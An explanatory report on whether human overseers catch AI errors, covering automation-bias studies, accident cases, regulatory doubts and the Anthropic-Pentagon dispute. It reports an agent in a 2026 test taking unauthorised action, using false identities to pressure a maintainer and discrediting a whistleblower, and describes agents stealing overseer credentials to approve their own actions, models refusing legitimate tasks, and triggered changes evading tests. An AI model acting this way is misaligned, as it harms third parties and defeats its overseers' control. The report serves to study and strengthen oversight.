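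Companies already use safety cases instead of a fixed number of miles or trials. Waymo uses a safety case and approval guidelines to decide whether a release is "safe enough", then uses crash statistics to check that decision later. OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training its models. In both examples, the company writing the safety case wants to proceed, so it has a reason to favour evidence that supports doing so.

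An outside assessor can reduce this bias by looking for hazards the company left out and testing the weakest claims. In the tank's safety case, the assessor might ask what happens if dirt jams the float switch. The claim that the valve will close is incomplete until someone has jammed a switch and watched the trip respond.

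## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

Human overseers catch some AI errors but miss many, especially when the AI is usually right and its mistake looks plausible. In one experiment, moderately experienced radiologists rated 81 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 25 percent when it was wrong. Overseers do better when they have independent information, enough time and the authority to refuse. In 2026, a British parliamentary committee and senior financial regulators acknowledged that a human in the loop may not be enough. Yet few oversight rules require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

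### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias long before modern AI. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right. Some students also had an automated aid, which was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that was wrong according to the gauges, students took that action 65 percent of the time.

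Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect among 27 radiologists in 2023. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated them on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
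|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. The supposed AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Rarer errors would mislead radiologists less often, but each one might be harder to notice.

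Language models can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. It averaged 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the group whose advice had no deliberate errors. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, so general training did not fully protect them.

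Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not carry over to trained air defence crews, but they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make some overseers too trusting.

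The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding a person tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt where the AI was better.

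A human overseer can make a good AI's decisions less accurate overall. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an overseer corrects four of its ten errors but also overrides seven of its correct answers. The final decisions are right in 90 + 4 − 7 = 87 cases. In a critical system, this could still be an improvement if the four corrected errors would have killed people and the seven needless overrides only caused delays. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard, and most of these experiments measured something close to it.

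### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an hour. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. People who approve almost every request get little practice at refusing one, though the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests may have been harmless.

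As users gain experience, many stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's study of agent use, published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run with automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. This approach may be sensible for programming, where a user can usually undo a change, but it would be riskier for an agent that controls a pump.

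He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested oversight of agents more directly. Their 248 participants supervised language model agents in six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in planning and carrying out the tasks could help, but participants readily trusted plans that only looked plausible. A reviewer at a water plant could approve a harmful plan in the same way, because every step might look reasonable if they don't know that a crew has drained one of the tanks.

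Better displays may not make human overseers more accurate. In 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people could find errors in the record of an AI agent's steps. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Designers therefore still need to check whether operators catch more errors with a new display, even if operators like it.

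### Losing the skill to work without AI

Overseers also need to be able to do the job themselves, both to recognise a bad answer and to take over when the AI fails. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that this ability can fade within months. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

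Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before they began using AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The comparison was not randomized, so differences between the patients or a busier schedule may explain part of the drop. Even so, an operator that names manual control as its fallback should not assume that staff who have worked with AI for years can still do the work as well as before.

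### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot air defence battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the computer's criteria for identifying these missiles covered types from around the world and were not tailored to those Iraq might use.

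Several other checks failed. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one type of identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew had no direct link to a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was about to hit them, and they fired, killing both airmen.

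The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. A human in the loop had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything the crew could see supported the computer's mistake.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to *Army of None*, by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready in preparation for an attack, thinking that somebody would still have to decide to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers became ready.

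The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement. That would have helped in the April 2003 shootdown, which a clear display of the firing mode might have prevented. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also needed a second source of information, because they might have reached the same conclusion after another minute looking at the same screen.

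### The Uber test car death

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 43 miles per hour with a safety operator behind the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
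| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It repeatedly changed its classification, discarding its record of her movement each time, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | It determined that a collision was imminent, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed its response by a second |
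| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

At 43 miles per hour (about 19 metres per second), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 55 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in just under three seconds at that speed. The alarm therefore came far too late for the operator to prevent the collision. An operator watching the road would probably have seen Herzberg in time, but this operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at a phone.

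Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and some months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its managers could review video of the operators but rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management, including its failure to guard against complacency, as a contributing factor.

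Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Htin calls an operator in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for design failures. The operator was distracted, but Uber had assigned one person to watch the road for hours in case a usually reliable machine made a mistake.

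### Why overseers miss errors

These cases have several causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a better stop button would not have kept the Uber operator watching the road, and the Patriot crew would have had only a minute to decide however attentive they were.

People become less vigilant when they watch for something that rarely happens. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for target objects. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Someone overseeing an AI that seldom fails is also watching for a rare event. Htin links the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia to the same problem. The plane's automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged,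 they could not recover the aircraft.

People miss more automation failures when they have other tasks. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers in a flight simulation to control an aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automated engine monitor. The volunteers detected about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was to watch the monitor caught nearly all of its failures. Control room operators who oversee AI on top of their existing duties are therefore likely to catch fewer errors than people in a trial where oversight was the only task.

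When a process moves too fast, even a perfectly alert person responds too late, like the tank operator described earlier. Training cannot fix this, so the designer has to use an automatic control or slow the process down.

A display can mislead overseers by presenting a guess as a measurement, as when the Patriot's screen labelled an aircraft a missile. It can also omit information they need, such as the system's current mode. Errors are even harder to catch when the AI detects things that people can't. Htin gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from pixel patterns too subtle for a doctor to see. The doctor can't verify such a finding from the image and needs another test, such as a biopsy.

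Some overseers see an error but can't act on it. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool did not decide coverage. Under such a target, a case manager who thinks a patient needs another week risks a poor performance review by approving it. Officials may count the case manager as a human in the loop, even though this person has almost no freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

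### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

The law and technology scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He cites evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and argues that the requirement can make matters worse. An agency can justify buying a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will correct it, and if the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer.

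Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, with evidence from experiments. The public could then review that justification. If no form of oversight worked well enough, the agency would have to choose a different system or do without one.

Htin illustrates the pressure on overseers with a social worker who uses a child welfare algorithm. The worker may be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing bias if they accept a biased recommendation. Htin would shift more responsibility to companies. Courts could find a company that deploys AI negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human limits. After an unexplained harm, they could also presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer had followed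 a recognised standard.

Green's argument is strongest where human review is the main safeguard, as in many decisions about benefits or bail. It is weaker for a chemical plant with an independent automatic shutdown, because an overseer's mistake there need not cause an accident. Removing ineffective overseers also would not repair a faulty AI, and people sometimes catch errors that the rules don't cover. But Green's point is that an agency should not take credit for a safeguard it has never tested, which can be true even if overseers are sometimes useful, and the experiments support it.

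### What improves oversight

The evidence that training helps depends on what people practise. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 volunteers run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the computer's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but they could still accept a wrong diagnosis. A pump operator may therefore learn more from practising with an AI that gives bad advice than from a lecture on automation bias.

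People also check an AI better if they form an opinion first. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI advice with designs that made people think before accepting it, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked them less. Htin suggests that judges likewise record their reasoning before seeing a risk score. A first opinion is more useful if it rests on separate evidence, such as a gauge that does not use the AI's sensor.

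Adding test errors keeps errors from becoming so rare that overseers miss them. Airports add false images of weapons to some X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people detect more of the rare targets that came later. A plant could similarly show operators an occasional bad command, as long as a separate control keeps it from reaching equipment if someone approves it.

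Planted errors also provide a way to measure how often an operator misses dangerous commands. The earlier calculation for a tank assumed one in 10. If an operator catches 54 of 60 planted errors, the measured miss rate is 10 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 20 percent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because an operator who spots every absurd command may still approve a wrong one that looks plausible.

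The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, with more than 100,000 women, provides evidence for smaller workloads. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest ones while one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious. Results published in 2025 showed 44 percent fewer readings and 29 percent more cancers found, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI, but it shows that people and AI can work well together when the AI directs attention to the cases most likely to need it.

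### A reviewer who refused

In a case from July 2026, human review succeeded against a capable AI agent. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of several models' ability to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

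The maintainer had advantages that the Patriot crew and the Uber operator lacked. The change could not take effect without approval, so doing nothing was safe. The maintainer did not have to decide quickly and had full authority to reject the change. They also had independent information. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student with no part in the test warned the maintainer that the change was malicious, and the agent then tried to discredit the student.

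This is one success, and nobody knows how many similar attempts would get past other reviewers. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, which would have stopped this agent before a stranger had to.

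### Attacks on the overseer

The agent's pressure on the maintainer was an attack on human oversight. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure human oversight of AI*, argue that the people and systems that oversee an AI give attackers a new target. Several of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They start from four conditions for effective oversight, each of which an attacker can try to undermine:

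- The overseer understands the system and the effects of intervening. False or missing information can prevent this.
- The overseer has the power to intervene. An attacker may cut the connection to the AI.
- The overseer is in control of their own actions. Threats can take this away, and someone with a stolen password can act in the overseer's name.
- The overseer intends to do the job properly. A bribe can change that, and poor working conditions can weaken it.

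Attackers have already defeated human oversight in industry by hiding damage from operators. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The operators could have stopped the machines but saw no reason to.

An override needs more access than the AI it controls, so the overseer's account is especially valuable to an attacker. Ditz and colleagues also warn that an AI agent might obtain an overseer's login details and approve its own actions. An operator can reduce these risks by keeping login details where the agent cannot reach them, monitoring the oversight system for intruders and testing it with simulated attacks. A fixed limit on the most dangerous actions, which even the overseer cannot change remotely, would still work if an attacker took over the account.

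### Official doubts in 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called in September for a British AI law and a new regulator. It found that the "mere presence" of a person does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee says that someone who reviews an automated decision must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission, practical power and time to act on that view.

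The committee addressed automated decisions about people, but its test applies equally well to a control room. The test has no legal force. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government made no commitments by the deadline.

Financial regulators came to doubt human oversight for a different reason, the number and speed of an agent's actions. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting at which experts from banks, technology companies and universities debated whether a human in the loop would be enough as AI becomes more complex. One member thought errors might become hard to detect from a system's outputs alone, so firms would have to monitor its components in real time. Some also worried that a kill switch could stop payments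 across the financial system along with the faulty AI. These were the members' own views, not the Bank's policy.

Senior officials soon made similar points in public. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden addressed the subject in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), and Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

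That month, the FSB published draft advice suggesting that financial firms train all staff to recognise automation bias, and that boards consider banning fully automated decisions in critical areas of business. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's approach to oversight as shaped by limits on how much people can review. An AI monitor can check far more actions than a person, but it may share the weaknesses of the AI it is checking.

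The Financial Stability Board (FSB) called for more human oversight in its final guidance, published in October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. 中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways.

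People can call for more oversight and still doubt that humans can approve every action. Suppose a bank's AI agents take 50,000 actions a day and a proper review takes 30 seconds. Reviewing them all would take about 417 hours, a full day's work for 52 people. If a trigger selects the riskiest 1 percent, one person can review them in just over four hours, but the bank then depends on the trigger to select the right actions.

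## Where do the requirements agree, and what happens when they conflict?

Most of the bodies that set conditions for AI in critical systems want a person to be able to intervene. Few require a person to approve every action, and none sets a general failure rate that an AI must meet.

| | Human oversight | Deterministic fallback | Restricted access | Reliability testing | Legal force | Exceptions | Who checks |
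|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Infrastructure agencies** | A person approves high-impact actions | Return to non-AI control at preset thresholds | Push-only data, least privilege | Staged tests, no pass mark | Advice, apart from US grid security rules | None needed, since operators may ignore advice | Mostly the operator |
| **EU (AI Act)** | A person can monitor, override and stop; two confirm a biometric match | Allowed, not expressly required | Protection against attacks | Provider declares accuracy, no minimum | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Military and national security uses; many older systems | Provider first, for infrastructure |
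| **Safety regulators** | People decide in aviation and nuclear power; some cars, pumps and trading programs act alone | Common, but varies by sector | Trading limits, road bans | More evidence where failure is worse; pass marks for some medical devices | Mostly binding, but AI rules for aircraft and reactors are unfinished | Medical device changes approved in advance | Usually the regulator |
| **US military** | "Appropriate" human judgment | None required; a weapon must stay within limits, stop or ask | Limits on time and area | Realistic tests, no figure | Pentagon directive | Four exempt groups, urgent-need waiver | Senior Pentagon officials |
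| **UN weapons talks** | Context-appropriate judgement and control | A way to deactivate, in some cases | Limits on targets, time and area | Users can anticipate effects | Draft that binds nobody | Not settled | Nobody yet |
| **AI developers** | OpenAI: review of high-stakes actions; Anthropic: a person who can stop machinery | Anthropic: a safe state and independent limits | Vetted users, account bans | No figure for customers | Contract | Negotiated with governments | The developer, from its own servers |

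### Approval, fallbacks and exceptions

The strongest calls for human approval concern actions that can wait, such as deleting records or changing a pumping schedule. For most high-risk systems, the EU asks only that a person be able to override or stop the AI, and Anthropic takes the same approach to machinery. The Pentagon and the UN draft call for human judgement, which a commander can exercise before launch.

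Only the infrastructure agencies explicitly ask for a return to non-AI control, and operators do not have to comply. Anthropic's contract terms similarly require limits that work independently of the model. The numerical reliability targets come from engineering standards such as IEC 61508 and apply to a protective function, not to the AI behind it. A medical device may have its own acceptance threshold that applies only to that device.

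Armed forces have the widest exceptions. The AI Act excludes purely military AI, the Pentagon can waive its own senior reviews, and developers can relax their terms for government customers. A supplier's contract may therefore be the only outside limit on how a military uses a general-purpose model. The US government's dispute with Anthropic began when the Pentagon asked the company to remove such limits.

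### The two limits that Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

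That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

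Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close".

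### Who should set limits on military use?

The Pentagon's main argument is democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces under laws passed by Congress, but not the heads of AI companies. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A crew with a minute to respond to a missile could not wait for an answer.

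Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic knew from training and testing how its models fail. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer later told the appeals court that the government could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

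The weapons limit is partly a technical matter. Tests can measure whether Claude can tell a tank from a bus, and a supplier's warning is useful evidence, like a crane maker's maximum load. How closely a government may watch its citizens is a political question, and a private contract is a poor place to settle it because the public has no say in the terms and the next supplier may not require the same ones.

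But "all lawful uses" gives limited protection where the law sets few limits. Directive 3000.09 lets some weapons choose their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress could set firmer limits that bind every supplier, as the Senate tried to do in its draft defence bill.

### Two courts reached different results

Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. On 26 March, a federal court in California suspended one designation and the wider bans. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges gave more weight to the military's need to choose its AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

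The final rulings differed partly because the laws do:

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who can create the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What creates it** | Sabotage or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive |
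| **Free speech** | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| **Chance to respond** | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's case rested on Michael's four-page memo, which he wrote after Hegseth announced the decision. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, provided it instead. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

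Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Lin's ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. A week later, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. It also cited uncertainty over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the one in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

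The evidence before the California court makes both incidents look less serious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the military operation. Even so, a commander could reasonably worry about a tool that might refuse a legitimate task, even if the supplier fixed the problem quickly.

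Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the 2018 law and concluded that the word covered deliberate, deceptive subversion. On her reading, a supplier that openly enforces its contract does not fit the definition. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

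Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point about contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). This could seriously affect safety, because if a company can lose its defence business after saying that its model is unfit for a task, other companies have a reason to keep such doubts to themselves.

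The two readings of "supply chain risk" can coexist because each applies to a different law. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile because the courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also said it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations.

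By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In an article that day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force for now. MeriTalk explained in April that it blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The California ruling lifted most of the wider ban on other federal agencies.

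### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract permits all lawful purposes, and its clause on autonomous weapons may add little to the Pentagon's own rules. In March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

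xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, Axios reported in February. The technology news site The Information reported in April that Google's classified contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The contract describes Google's AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of what a product is intended for is weaker than a ban, and "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon as much room in the contract as it does in Directive 3000.09.

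OpenAI's contract wording was looser than Anthropic's, but OpenAI kept more technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that it operates, and not on devices such as drones. In a leaked note to staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its stricter terms. It could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or the risk scores that a monitor recorded for them.

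The Pentagon had said it feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation. Under the two companies' arrangements, OpenAI had more technical ability to interfere than Anthropic did. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to interfere, but that reply relies on trust, which the government cannot test as it can test software.

### When the supplier can change or stop the model

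A supplier's power to stop a model can be a safeguard. Suppose a hosted model starts recommending dangerous chlorine doses to several water companies. The supplier may notice the pattern before any one customer does, and it can stop the model for all of them.

The developer's power to stop the model is also a hazard. If the developer stops it by mistake during a flood, every company that depends on the model loses it at once, which makes the developer a source of common-cause failure. An army that uses one model for planning, supply and intelligence has the same weakness, and an enemy could exploit it by breaking into the developer's control system.

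Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. The model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test first. The government then argued that its real concern was what Anthropic might put into the next version.

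The two courts assessed that risk differently. The California court noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit's majority, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, replied that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Refusing updates would prevent the supplier from changing the model, but the military would gradually fall behind.

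Testing reduces the risk from new versions but cannot remove it. Suppose a new version refuses one legitimate request in 1,000. A test with 300 randomly chosen requests has only a 26 percent chance of revealing the problem, and testers would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Random tests would almost certainly miss a change designed to appear only after a rare phrase. This supports the majority's technical concern, but it applies to every supplier's models, including those that replaced Claude.

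Military buyers also want to change models themselves. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade after purchase. To do so without depending on the supplier's goodwill, it needs both the technical means and suitable rights in the software.

A buyer can reduce its dependence on the supplier by keeping a tested version on its own computers, installing a new version only after it passes the same tests, and keeping the old one in reserve. The buyer should also control the off switch. An independent limit on what the model can do with a weapon or a pump works whether a bad command comes from sabotage, a training error or an attacker, so nobody has to judge the supplier's motives first.

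The supplier can then no longer withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A contract could partly make up for this by requiring the supplier to report serious faults and the buyer to respond within a set time. For hosted models, it could require notice before a change or suspension, except in emergencies. Without that exception, a supplier that found someone using a stolen account to attack a water company might have to leave the account active until the notice period ended.
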